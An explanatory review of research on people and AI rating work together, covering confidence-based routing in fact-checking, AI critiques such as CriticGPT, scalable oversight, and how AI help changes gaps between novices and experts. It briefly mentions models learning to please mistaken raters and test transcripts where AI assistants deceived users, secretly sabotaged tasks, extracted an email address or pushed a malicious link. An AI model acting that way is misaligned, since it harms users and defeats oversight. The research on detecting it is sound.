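Marking a chatbot's sentences as accurate or inaccurate is a form of annotation, and another AI can now often do it better than a person. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that people could still help by checking only the sentences the AI rater had low confidence in. At first, these people did best when they saw the AI's evidence but not its verdict. A broader test in 2026 found almost no benefit from dividing the work this way.

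### Ratings as annotations

Developers use ratings to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Shah, Irpan and colleagues note in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that rating an answer is easier, faster and cheaper than writing a good one. But the model learns to give answers that raters prefer, even where the raters are wrong. For example, tired raters may default to rating longer answers higher, and a model trained on their ratings can learn to write long answers.

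Rating also gets harder as the answers improve. Research on using AI to help people supervise AI is called "scalable oversight" or "amplified oversight". Once the AI rater is more accurate than the people, having them review its verdicts can make the ratings worse, because they may overturn more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

Routing avoids some of this problem by having the AI rate the items where its confidence is high and people rate the rest. This can work even if the people are worse than the AI on average, as long as they are better on the items they receive.

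### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and their majority vote was the gold standard.

The AI rater was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. If 24 of 33 usable runs rated a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.73.

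The human raters were 475 online participants, recruited for general competence rather than fact-checking skill. They could search the web but had no help from the AI rater. Individually, they were right 75.1 percent of the time. The table compares their majority votes with the AI's ratings. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

| | All 1,918 sentences | AI confidence above 0.62 (1,638) | AI confidence 0.62 or lower (280) |
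|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% | about 92% | 60.5% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% | about 82% | 71.3% |

The sentences that troubled the AI were harder for people too, but people's accuracy fell much less. Replacing the AI's verdicts with theirs on these 280 sentences therefore raised the total:

gain = 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

That brought accuracy to 89.3 percent, significantly better than the AI alone (p = 0.012), and people had to rate only 15 percent of the sentences. When a later group rated the same 280 sentences after being shown the AI's evidence, their majority votes were right 84.5 percent of the time, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3 percent.

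The first gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-off of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. But many other cut-offs below 0.74 also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone, so the result does not depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

Routing also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. Going by the percentages, the AI got about 236 sentences wrong and was confident about roughly 125 of them, so nobody checked those. Even with the best human help, they made up about three-quarters of the remaining errors.

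### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

Before obtaining the 91.3 percent result, Jain and colleagues tested what raters should see. One group worked unaided and nine saw different parts of the AI's output, with about 72 people in each group. Some groups saw only search results, which were links with short extracts. Others also saw the evidence, a short list of word-for-word quotations that the AI chose. The fuller versions added the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. One group saw two outputs supporting opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate.

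The next table gives individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45 percent figure is calculated from the other numbers in its row.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
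| Two opposing arguments | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict together helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence did not prevent this harm, and a verdict shown with only its confidence also misled people. Showing either the verdict or the reasoning alone helped when the AI was right and did not cause a significant loss when it was wrong.

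Evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Raters still had to draw their own conclusion from the quotations. The quotations could also be useful when the verdict was not, since the AI might find the right page and then misread it. By contrast, a ready-made verdict gives raters something to anchor on, as GPT-4's proposed themes did for the crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*

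The debate may have failed for practical reasons. The AI had not been trained to argue both sides, and raters had twice as much text to read as those in any other group and may have ignored it.

The best version depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with no help, showing reasoning and a verdict raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. Showing evidence raised accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. If people always reacted this way, evidence would be better as long as the AI was right on less than about 74 percent of the items, and reasoning with a verdict would be better above that. Routing sends people the items on which the AI is often wrong, so evidence is the better choice for them. A verdict would probably have helped people more on the sentences the AI was confident about, but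 the AI was already better than people on those.

The harm from showing reasoning with a verdict is well established (p < 0.001). The overall benefit of evidence is less certain (p = 0.023). Evidence was the only one of nine kinds of help that significantly raised accuracy, and even if none of the nine had any effect, nine independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 37 percent of the time.

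Raters took longer per sentence with all nine kinds of help, and longest with search results alone. An accuracy bonus equal to an hour's pay did not significantly raise overall accuracy. It did seem to help unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong, where their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 67.1 percent (p = 0.049). But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still followed its mistakes when they could earn the bonus.

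### The benefit disappeared as raters gained practice

The researchers ran a third round with the same pool of raters, many of whom had by then done this task or similar ones. Unaided individual accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on all the sentences, and from 67.3 percent in the second round to 74.1 percent on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| Who rated the uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
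|---|---|
| AI (no routing) | 87.7% |
| Practised people, unaided | 90.3% |
| Practised people with evidence | 90.5% |
| Practised people with evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's confidence | 88.9% |

Routing still helped, but evidence now added only 0.2 points. Showing people everything lowered their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent (p = 0.004).

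These results cast doubt on whether evidence produced the two-point gain in the headline comparison. The 89.3 percent came from the first round, when the task was new to the raters, while the 91.3 percent came from a later session open to everyone who had taken part before. Individually, the raters in that later session were right on 75.1 percent of the uncertain sentences, hardly better than the practised raters who later worked unaided. Practice may therefore account for much of the apparent benefit of evidence, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it could help explain the high score.

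It is less clear what the raters had learned. They may have become better at searching, or picked up good habits from the AI's evidence in earlier sessions. Weaker raters may also have stopped taking part. This is possible because the study compared rounds of work from one pool rather than following individuals. The size of the improvement in majority votes is also uncertain. They were right 85.8 percent of the time in the third round, but the paper gives the first-round figure as 80.6 percent in one place and 84.7 percent in another.

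### A test on many kinds of question

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 items from nine sources to test whether routing works more generally. Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, also directed this one. The items included facts to look up, questions about long stories, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles, and transcripts in which some AI assistants deceived their users or secretly sabotaged a task.

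GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence. At least three of 420 online participants also answered each item. They could use the web and other AI tools but could not rely on AI alone, so they were not strictly unaided. The researchers excluded the items from one source, on which the AI scored 98.3 percent. They used 40 percent of the remaining items to set the cut-offs for routing and tested them on the other 952.

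On the test items, the AI scored 68.9 percent and the majority vote of people scored 49.9 percent. The best routing method reached 69.3 percent, 0.4 points above the AI alone. That gain amounts to about four items, and the researchers estimate that their study had only a 5.4 percent chance of detecting an effect so small.

The AI was wrong and the majority of people right on only 8.9 percent of items, so even perfect routing would have reached just under 78 percent accuracy. Actual routing achieved about a twentieth of the possible gain, because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items should go to people.

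The AI's confidence was least useful for the transcripts. It was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one only about half the time. Yet people and the AI detected different problems. In one set of transcripts, people caught an assistant steering the conversation to get a researcher's email address, while the AI caught suspicious links disguised as educational material. Routing by type of threat might therefore work better than routing by confidence. But each set had only about 60 test transcripts, so this pattern needs a larger test.

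### Showing the AI's two likeliest answers

The researchers also tried two ways of helping people with the items the AI was least confident about. In one, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The table gives individual accuracy on the 122 test items.

| | AI right (46 items) | AI wrong (76 items) | All 122 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the two answers | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
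| People with the two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |

People who had the two answers did about as well as the AI, which scored 37.7 percent. The gain was statistically significant only on items the AI got right. The items it got wrong contributed about a third of the overall gain because there were more of them, but that part could be due to chance. When people's answers were combined by majority vote, their score rose only from 35.2 to 38.5 percent, a difference of four items.

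Xu, Dahmani and colleagues describe this pattern as over-reliance. When the AI's main answer was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61 percent of the time, but they scored no lower on those items than people who had not seen the suggestions. In the DeepMind study, by contrast, seeing reasoning and a verdict clearly made people do worse when the AI was wrong. Seeing a second answer may have limited the harm, since it was sometimes right, although participants tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second even when the second was correct.

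In the other method, the AI broke each question into an average of nine smaller ones, asked people the ones it was unsure of and combined the answers. This helped with questions that required several separate facts, but it got every answer wrong on the 17 transcripts in this part of the test. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI divided the task into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and never asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

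### Why the two studies differ

Routing works only if people do better than the AI on the items they receive. They did in the DeepMind study but not in the broader one.

| Accuracy | DeepMind: all items | DeepMind: AI least sure | Broader test: all items | Broader test: AI least sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% | 68.9% | 37.7% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% | 71.3% | 49.9% | 35.2% |

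One reason is that some questions are harder to check than others. Anyone with a search engine has a fair chance of checking a single factual sentence, but most people cannot work out a graduate-level chemistry problem however long they search. On a set of science questions, the majority vote was right 44.3 percent of the time, compared with 68.2 percent for the AI.

The number of possible answers probably matters too, as it may have for the medical students who judged lung scans. In the DeepMind study, rejecting a wrong verdict was enough to be right. Many questions in the broader test offered several options or no options at all, so people who rejected a wrong answer still had to find the right one.

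The broader test was also stricter, because its cut-offs were chosen on one set of items and accuracy was measured on another. It had no condition in which people saw evidence without an answer, the kind of help that had worked best for the DeepMind raters before they gained practice.

People can sometimes improve on a stronger AI even when they review everything. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an AI that helps people check whether a request for a default judgment meets each legal requirement. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The AI beat unassisted people on every requirement, but people working with it caught most of its mistakes and did better than the AI alone on most requirements. Its wrong recommendations led them into some mistakes they would not have made unassisted, but they gained more from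 the correct ones. Checking one defined requirement at a time, rather than judging a whole case, may have helped.

### Written critiques of AI answers

An AI can also help raters by listing possible problems in an answer. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), evaluators found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which describes a dataset for this kind of research, puts the increase at about 50 percent.

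McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, extended the idea to computer code. They paid contractors to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then trained a model called CriticGPT to point out such bugs. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience programming in Python, reviewed code with or without its help. Those with help started from CriticGPT's critique. They often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own.

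CriticGPT alone caught more of the hidden bugs than contractors working alone. On a second set of code, with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors using CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than contractors without it, but not more complete than CriticGPT's own. The contractors made the critiques more precise by removing some of the problems CriticGPT had invented, but the assisted critiques still contained more false or trivial complaints than those of people working alone. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that other trainers preferred the assisted critiques to unassisted ones more than 60 percent of the time.

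In another test, McAleese and colleagues looked at answers in ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who saw its critique gave the answer a substantially lower rating in 24 percent of cases. Second raters without critiques did so in 6 percent of cases. This comparison may overstate how much critiques help, because the 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some of those raters may also have been persuaded by an incorrect critique. Even so, CriticGPT was useful for deciding which answers to check again.

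Later studies have mostly found that critiques or similar tools help evaluators find more problems. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people answered exam questions less accurately than an AI but did better than the AI when they judged its answers. In one mathematics test, the AI's answers were 46.1 percent accurate, and people who critiqued them reached 53.1 percent. People who judged the AI's critiques of those answers reached 56.3 percent, which was still low but about 9 points above the critiques themselves. In an English test with a larger model, judging a critique took 15.5 minutes, compared with 22.4 for answering the questions.

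*ExCritique* (2026) tested a visual tool for evaluating large numbers of AI-written explanations. Even in a short session, participants found a greater number of problematic explanations with it than with a simpler tool. Such a tool can help people decide where to look, like the colour cues that marked doubtful boxes in street scenes.

But a critique also draws attention away from whatever it leaves out. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), which considers AI critiques of scientific papers, reports that a detailed critique can cover many issues while influencing which ones people notice. The clinicians who overlooked unmarked passages in pre-annotated hospital notes had a similar problem. So besides counting the flaws that raters find with a critique's help, researchers need to count the flaws the critique missed and check whether people without it would have found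 them.

### Raters with specialist knowledge

Most of the raters in these studies were not specialists. The DeepMind raters came from a general online pool, and Xu, Dahmani and colleagues say their results could be very different with experts, particularly on the science questions. Even the experienced programmers who worked with CriticGPT sometimes lacked knowledge they needed, such as how a particular code library works.

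A specialist might add more because they can recognise errors that no web search would reveal. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess AI-written reviews of research papers. One scientist thought the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, while the human reviews made points that could come only from years of experience. If that is generally true, scientists and AI should be able to improve on each other's reviews. But comparing finished reviews does not show how well a scientist would do with an AI's help.

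In the DeepMind study, evidence no longer clearly helped raters once they had become better at the task. This might mean that evidence mainly helps beginners, but Jain and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether the benefit had shrunk. A fairer test would give newcomers and trained fact-checkers the same sentences at the same time, with and without evidence, and compare how much the evidence helped each group.

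## When assistance narrows the gap between novices and experts

AI suggestions narrow the gap between novices and experts most when they are usually right, because a novice can accept a correct label almost as easily as an expert can. Experts keep their advantage when suggestions are wrong. Few studies have directly tested whether assistance changes the gap. In the clearest test, on a business writing task, AI closed three-quarters of the gap while people had it, but a sizable gap returned once they lost access.

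### A formula for the assisted gap

A reviewer's assisted accuracy is a·k + (1 − a)·c, where a is the AI's accuracy, k the keep rate and c the correction rate. Suppose experts (E) and novices (N) review the same suggestions, so that a is the same for both. Subtracting the novices' accuracy from the experts' gives

assisted gap = a(kE − kN) + (1 − a)(cE − cN)

As AI suggestions become more accurate, the gap between novices and experts depends more on how reliably each group keeps correct suggestions and less on how reliably they fix wrong ones.

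In an invented example, experts label 85 percent of items correctly unaided and novices 65 percent. With AI assistance, both groups keep 95 percent of the correct suggestions. Experts fix 70 percent of the wrong ones and novices 30 percent.

| AI's accuracy | Experts with AI | Novices with AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.825 | 0.625 | 0.20 |
| 0.57 | 0.843 | 0.671 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
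| 0.95 | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.02 |

An AI that is right 80 percent of the time cuts the gap between novices and experts from 0.20 to 0.08. An AI that is right half the time leaves the gap at 0.20 and makes both groups slightly worse than they were unaided. The most accurate AI almost closes the gap, but both groups then score below the AI alone.

Help starts to pay when assisted accuracy equals unaided accuracy, u. Solving a·k + (1 − a)·c = u for a gives

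break-even accuracy = (u − c) / (k − c)

For novices this is (0.65 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.54, and for experts it is (0.85 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.60. Between 0.54 and 0.60, novices gain and experts lose, as in the table's second row.

To see why, suppose each group's unaided accuracy is the same on items the AI gets right as on items it gets wrong. A correct suggestion then raises a novice's chance of choosing the right label by 30 points, from 0.65 to 0.95, and a wrong one lowers it by 35. For an expert, a correct suggestion adds 10 points and a wrong one takes away 15. A wrong suggestion hurts the novice more, but the expert needs more correct suggestions to make up for each wrong one because each correct one helps so little.

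In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the most and least experienced radiologists differed by 2.6 points when the AI was right and by 25.7 points when it was wrong. If those differences held, the gap would be about 10 points with an AI that is right 70 percent of the time and about 4 points with one that is right 95 percent of the time. They probably would not hold, because people tend to notice fewer of an AI's errors when it is usually right.

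### Three ways a gap can close

The gap can shrink because novices improve, experts get worse, or both groups converge on the AI's answers. The next table continues the invented example with an AI that is right 80 percent of the time.

| | Experts | Novices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Novices improve | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Experts get worse | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
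| Both accept every suggestion | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Assistance can narrow the gap between novices and experts because novices improve or because experts get worse, and Fort and Sagot's scores for their two annotators include a case of each. Telling which happened requires each group's scores with and without assistance, not just the gap between their assisted scores.

Convergence is harder to detect. If everyone accepts every suggestion, k is 1 and c is 0 for both groups, so the gap is zero however much the experts know. But a score close to the AI's own doesn't prove that people copied it. Someone who keeps 90 percent of the correct suggestions and fixes 40 percent of the wrong ones scores 0.80, the same as this AI alone. A researcher therefore needs the keep and correction rates for each group, and preferably unaided answers to the same items. If experts give the AI's wrong answers much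 more often after seeing them than when unaided, the suggestions have led them to repeat its mistakes.

Convergence may still improve novices' work. In the example, accepting every suggestion would raise the novices' accuracy by 15 points and lower the experts' by 5. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that people can do better by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are, but that it is then unclear why a person should be involved at all, unless there are legal or ethical reasons. A project that could afford only novices would benefit from the AI, but the AI alone would produce the same labels.

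### Testing the change in the gap directly

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, designed their experiment around the test that the business-text study lacked. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria. Participants had to find the cause in a short report and propose a solution. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

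The researchers compared people who had completed more than half of a degree or other post-school course with people who had less education. This is a different gap from the one between expert and novice annotators, but the same analysis would work for both. They fitted the equation

score = β₀ + β₁H + β₂T + β₃(H × T)

where H is 1 for more educated people and T is 1 for people with the assistant. Without AI, the gap is β₁. With AI, it is β₁ + β₃. So β₃ is the interaction, the change in the gap.

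The results use a scale where 0 is the average score of less educated people without AI, and one unit is the standard deviation of their scores, a measure of how widely they vary.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| With AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Gain | 1.24 | 0.83 | −0.41 |

The change of −0.41 is significant at the 1 percent level. The remaining gap of 0.14 is not significant (p = 0.110) and would count as closed by the reasoning in the business-text study. Cruces and colleagues instead describe the narrowing as incomplete and conclude that education still matters when people have to judge and use what the AI writes.

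Both groups improved, but less educated people improved more, which narrowed the gap. Some of the narrowing probably came from answers becoming more alike as people copied the assistant's text. Among people who used the assistant, 64 percent of answers included AI text copied in full, and less educated people were 10 percentage points more likely to do this. More educated people gave the assistant more detailed instructions and more often mixed its text with their own.

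An AI model graded the answers, and it may have scored AI-written text too highly. However, two economics students who graded a tenth of the answers by hand, without knowing who had used the assistant, gave similar scores. The researchers suspect that 13 percent of the people without the assistant secretly used another AI, which would make the assistant's benefit look smaller than it was.

### How the cases compare

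| Case | AI alone compared with unaided people | Form of help | Who gained more | Test of the change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business texts (Neuberger and colleagues) | Slightly better than the average person on mentions and relations | Suggestions | Probably novices | No, only a separate test in each condition |
| Faces in video (Xu and colleagues) | Slightly worse | High-precision pre-annotations | Veterans | No, only separate comparisons |
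| Faces in video (same study) | Slightly worse | High-recall pre-annotations | Both groups in speed, mainly veterans in recall | No, only separate comparisons |
| Marine animals (Radeta and colleagues) | Worse | Suggestions in live video | Non-experts | Unclear |
| Skin lesions (Tschandl and colleagues) | Better | A probability for each diagnosis | Less experienced people, slightly | Yes, by correlating experience with gain |
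| Chest X-rays (Yu and colleagues) | Varied by case | A probability for each finding | No clear difference | Yes |
| Business email (Cruces and colleagues) | Probably better | Chat assistant | Less educated people | Yes |

An AI needs to be compared with novices and experts separately, because comparing it with people in general can be misleading. The marine AI, for example, was worse than the human annotators overall but could still help non-experts with turtles and seabirds.

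Experts may also gain little because they ignore good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a radiology experiment in which AI predictions did not improve average performance because radiologists gave them too little weight. Wrongly overruling the AI lowers an expert's keep rate in the formula. This can also narrow the gap, but only because experts miss gains they could have made.

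The form of assistance matters because it determines what annotators still have to do themselves. A beginner doesn't have to think of a relation that the AI has already suggested, but if the AI draws boxes around the easy faces, annotators still have to find the hard ones.

### Why veterans sometimes gain more

Xu and colleagues classified face annotators as veterans if they had more than 17 months' experience, the median. With the high-precision AI, only veterans finished faster than their unaided counterparts, whereas the high-recall AI saved time for both groups. With both AIs, most of the gain in recall came from veterans.

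The gap formula has to change for tasks like this, because people must also find what the AI missed. Let r be the AI's recall and f the share of its misses that a person adds. If people keep every correct box,

assisted recall = r + (1 − r)·f

Suppose veterans find 92 percent of faces unaided and novices find 90 percent. Suppose also that the AI misses mostly hard faces, and that veterans find 70 percent of hard faces and novices find 40 percent.

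| | Veterans | Novices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.920 | 0.900 | 0.020 |
| AI that finds 88% of faces | 0.964 | 0.928 | 0.036 |
| AI that finds 97% of faces | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.009 |

In this invented case, both AIs help everyone, but the one that finds fewer faces nearly doubles the gap. It does the easy work that both groups could already do and leaves the harder work, which veterans do better. The AI with higher recall also does much of the harder work. The real high-recall AI helped novices catch up less than this invented one does.

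The time savings may have another cause. Veterans were slower than novices overall, and Xu and colleagues suggest that this was because veterans were paid by the hour and knew what pace was acceptable. If so, veterans had more time to save because they were not working at full speed.

Experts can also gain more than novices when they are much better at fixing errors. If the experts in the first invented example corrected 80 percent of wrong suggestions instead of 70, they would benefit from any AI that was right more than a third of the time. Novices would still need one that was right 54 percent of the time. With an AI that was right half the time, experts' accuracy would rise from 0.85 to 0.875 and novices' would fall from 0.65 to 0.625, so the gap would grow from 0.20 to 0.25.

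Outside annotation, AI has helped stronger performers more in some studies. Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received business advice from an AI. Those who had been doing well earned more, while those who had been doing badly earned less. Entrepreneurs have to work out which advice suits their business, and they have no equivalent of a gold standard to check it against. In another study Cruces and colleagues cite, better debaters gained more from AI in a university competition.

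The evidence that senior clinicians gain more is weaker, because the study in which senior dentists gained more than juniors had only four people in each group.

### What meta-analyses add

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, mainly to test whether people and AI together beat the better of the two working alone. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met their criteria, which included reporting scores for people alone, AI alone and the combination. These papers described 106 experiments and yielded 370 comparisons.

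The researchers expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, an effect size corrected for small samples. A positive g in the table means people with AI did better than the baseline.

| Experiments | Baseline | g |
|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | +0.64 |
| All | Better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| AI better than people | People alone | +0.74 |
| AI better than people | AI alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | People alone | +0.46 |

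AI usually helped people, but people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. On average, the combination outperformed both only when people alone did better than the AI alone. In one experiment, which used the same AI accuracy and the same pool of participants for different tasks, people scored 55 percent on fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. On pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent.

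Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are better at judging when to trust the AI. If this also holds for individuals, novices who are worse than the AI should improve a lot with its help but still score below it. Experts who are better than the AI should improve less and score above it. That would fit the invented example, in which experts correct more of the AI's errors.

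But the meta-analysis does not test this, because it compares experiments that differed in much more than the participants' skill. The type of participant, such as crowdworkers or doctors, had no significant effect on the results, but this comparison could easily miss a narrowing gap because the doctors and crowdworkers were mostly doing different tasks. A study can measure a change in the gap only if it gives novices and experts the same task.

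Results varied widely around the average of −0.23, and nearly all the variation reflected real differences between experiments. Tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as most annotation does, averaged −0.27. Open-ended tasks such as writing averaged +0.19, but only 34 comparisons covered these and the gain could be due to chance. Studies in which AI helped people also appeared more likely to be published, so the +0.64 may be too high.

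### Whether the experiments gave people a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reexamined all 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session and 30 items, with no practice and no feedback about the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback.

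Compared with the better of people or AI alone, people working with AI averaged −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it. Neither average is clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differ from each other is tentative. When the AI also explained its answers, the averages were further apart, at −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. People may need to see which explanations were wrong before they can use the AI's explanations well.

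No study in the collection randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so something else about these experiments may explain the difference. The result for explanations with feedback also comes from only 24 comparisons. The argument still matters for novices, who have the most to learn about both the task and the AI. An annotation project could test it by showing some novices and some experts the right label after each item and comparing how their correction rates change.

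Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies that had published results for each item, and found that people learned to align their answers with a better AI when they had useful signals. Feedback could therefore narrow the experience gap by teaching novices to catch more errors, or by teaching everyone to follow the AI.

### A larger synthesis from 2026

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new synthesis, covering only generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents found and selected the papers and extracted the figures, collecting 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better overall than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons, about 9 percent, included a score for the AI alone.

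Crowdworkers gained less than other participants. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that novices gain most, because crowdworkers are not simply novices. They may have had different tasks or less reason to try hard, and many of the other participants were probably students or professionals who were new to the task. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory.

The automated method adds some uncertainty. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent from another company agreed with 83 percent of the decisions about which full papers to include, and most disagreements were over papers it could not open. The second agent found no errors in the figures taken from another 30 papers.

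### Equalizer or amplifier

Researchers who see AI as an equalizer expect it to help weaker workers most. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the argument that a chatbot's draft is equally good whether or not the person who asks for it has a PhD, and that if AI adds the same amount to everyone's output, differences between people shrink in relative terms.

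But relative measures can suggest that the gap has narrowed when the absolute difference is unchanged. Suppose an expert produces 20 units and a novice 10, and AI adds 30 to each. The expert now produces 50 and the novice 40. The expert's output has fallen from twice the novice's to 1.25 times, but the difference is still 10 units. In percentage terms, the novice gained 300 percent and the expert 150. If AI instead tripled everyone's output, the percentage gains would be equal and the difference would grow from 10 units to 30. Labelling scores also cannot exceed 100 percent, so experts who start near the top have less room to improve.

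*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) argues that AI equalizes performance only on routine tasks with clear quality criteria. On complex tasks, it argues, AI amplifies expertise because experts are better than novices at defining the problem, judging the output and steering the AI to improve it. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so an expert's corrections improve the output while a novice's misconceptions make it worse. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) likewise argues that AI is more useful to people who are good at directing it and verifying its output.

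The observations behind An's argument are limited to informal notes on about 10 to 20 colleagues at a software company in Beijing. Their tasks varied, and An judged quality together with the people involved. An describes the observations as a source of hypotheses and acknowledges that few experiments directly compare the two effects. The paper's example of a senior lawyer spotting an exemption that a junior misses is hypothetical.

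An's account of earlier research also has problems. An says the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI most reliably helps lower performers on well-defined tasks, but the article reports no such result. An also says that business consultants of all levels in another study benefited about equally on tasks within the AI's abilities, but according to Cruces and colleagues, the weaker consultants in that study improved by about 43 percent and the stronger ones by 17.

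Annotation offers less room for amplification than the work An describes. Someone reviewing a suggestion usually doesn't define the problem or write the prompt, and cannot steer the AI with follow-up questions. The reviewer only judges the output, which the formula represents as the keep and correction rates. Expertise can widen the gap only if experts are much better at rejecting wrong labels and the AI is wrong often enough for this to matter, or if the AI leaves the hard items for them to find.

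Task complexity does not neatly explain the results of the annotation studies either. Marking a face takes no specialist knowledge, yet the high-precision AI seems to have helped experienced annotators more. The strongest evidence that suggestions helped beginners catch up comes from identifying relations in business texts, which beginners found very hard. In both cases, what the AI left for people to do is more informative than the complexity of the task. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving novices and experts easy and hard items with equally accurate suggestions.

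### Whether a narrower gap lasts

People may score higher with AI without getting better at the task. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with 1,222 people in the United States. Participants worked on fraction problems or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others without it. In the fraction experiments, the AI already had the right answer to each problem, so people could get it by typing a single word. Those with the AI then lost access without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

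| Problems without AI | Solved: had used AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had used AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, though in the second experiment that difference could be due to chance.

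The first experiment overestimated the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could solve that many without being able to do fractions. The rule removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it. In the second experiment, the researchers instead based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The loss shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained significant (p = 0.019).

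In that experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints and 77 percent for people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the first test. But the people with AI chose how to use it, and less motivated people may have been more likely to ask for answers.

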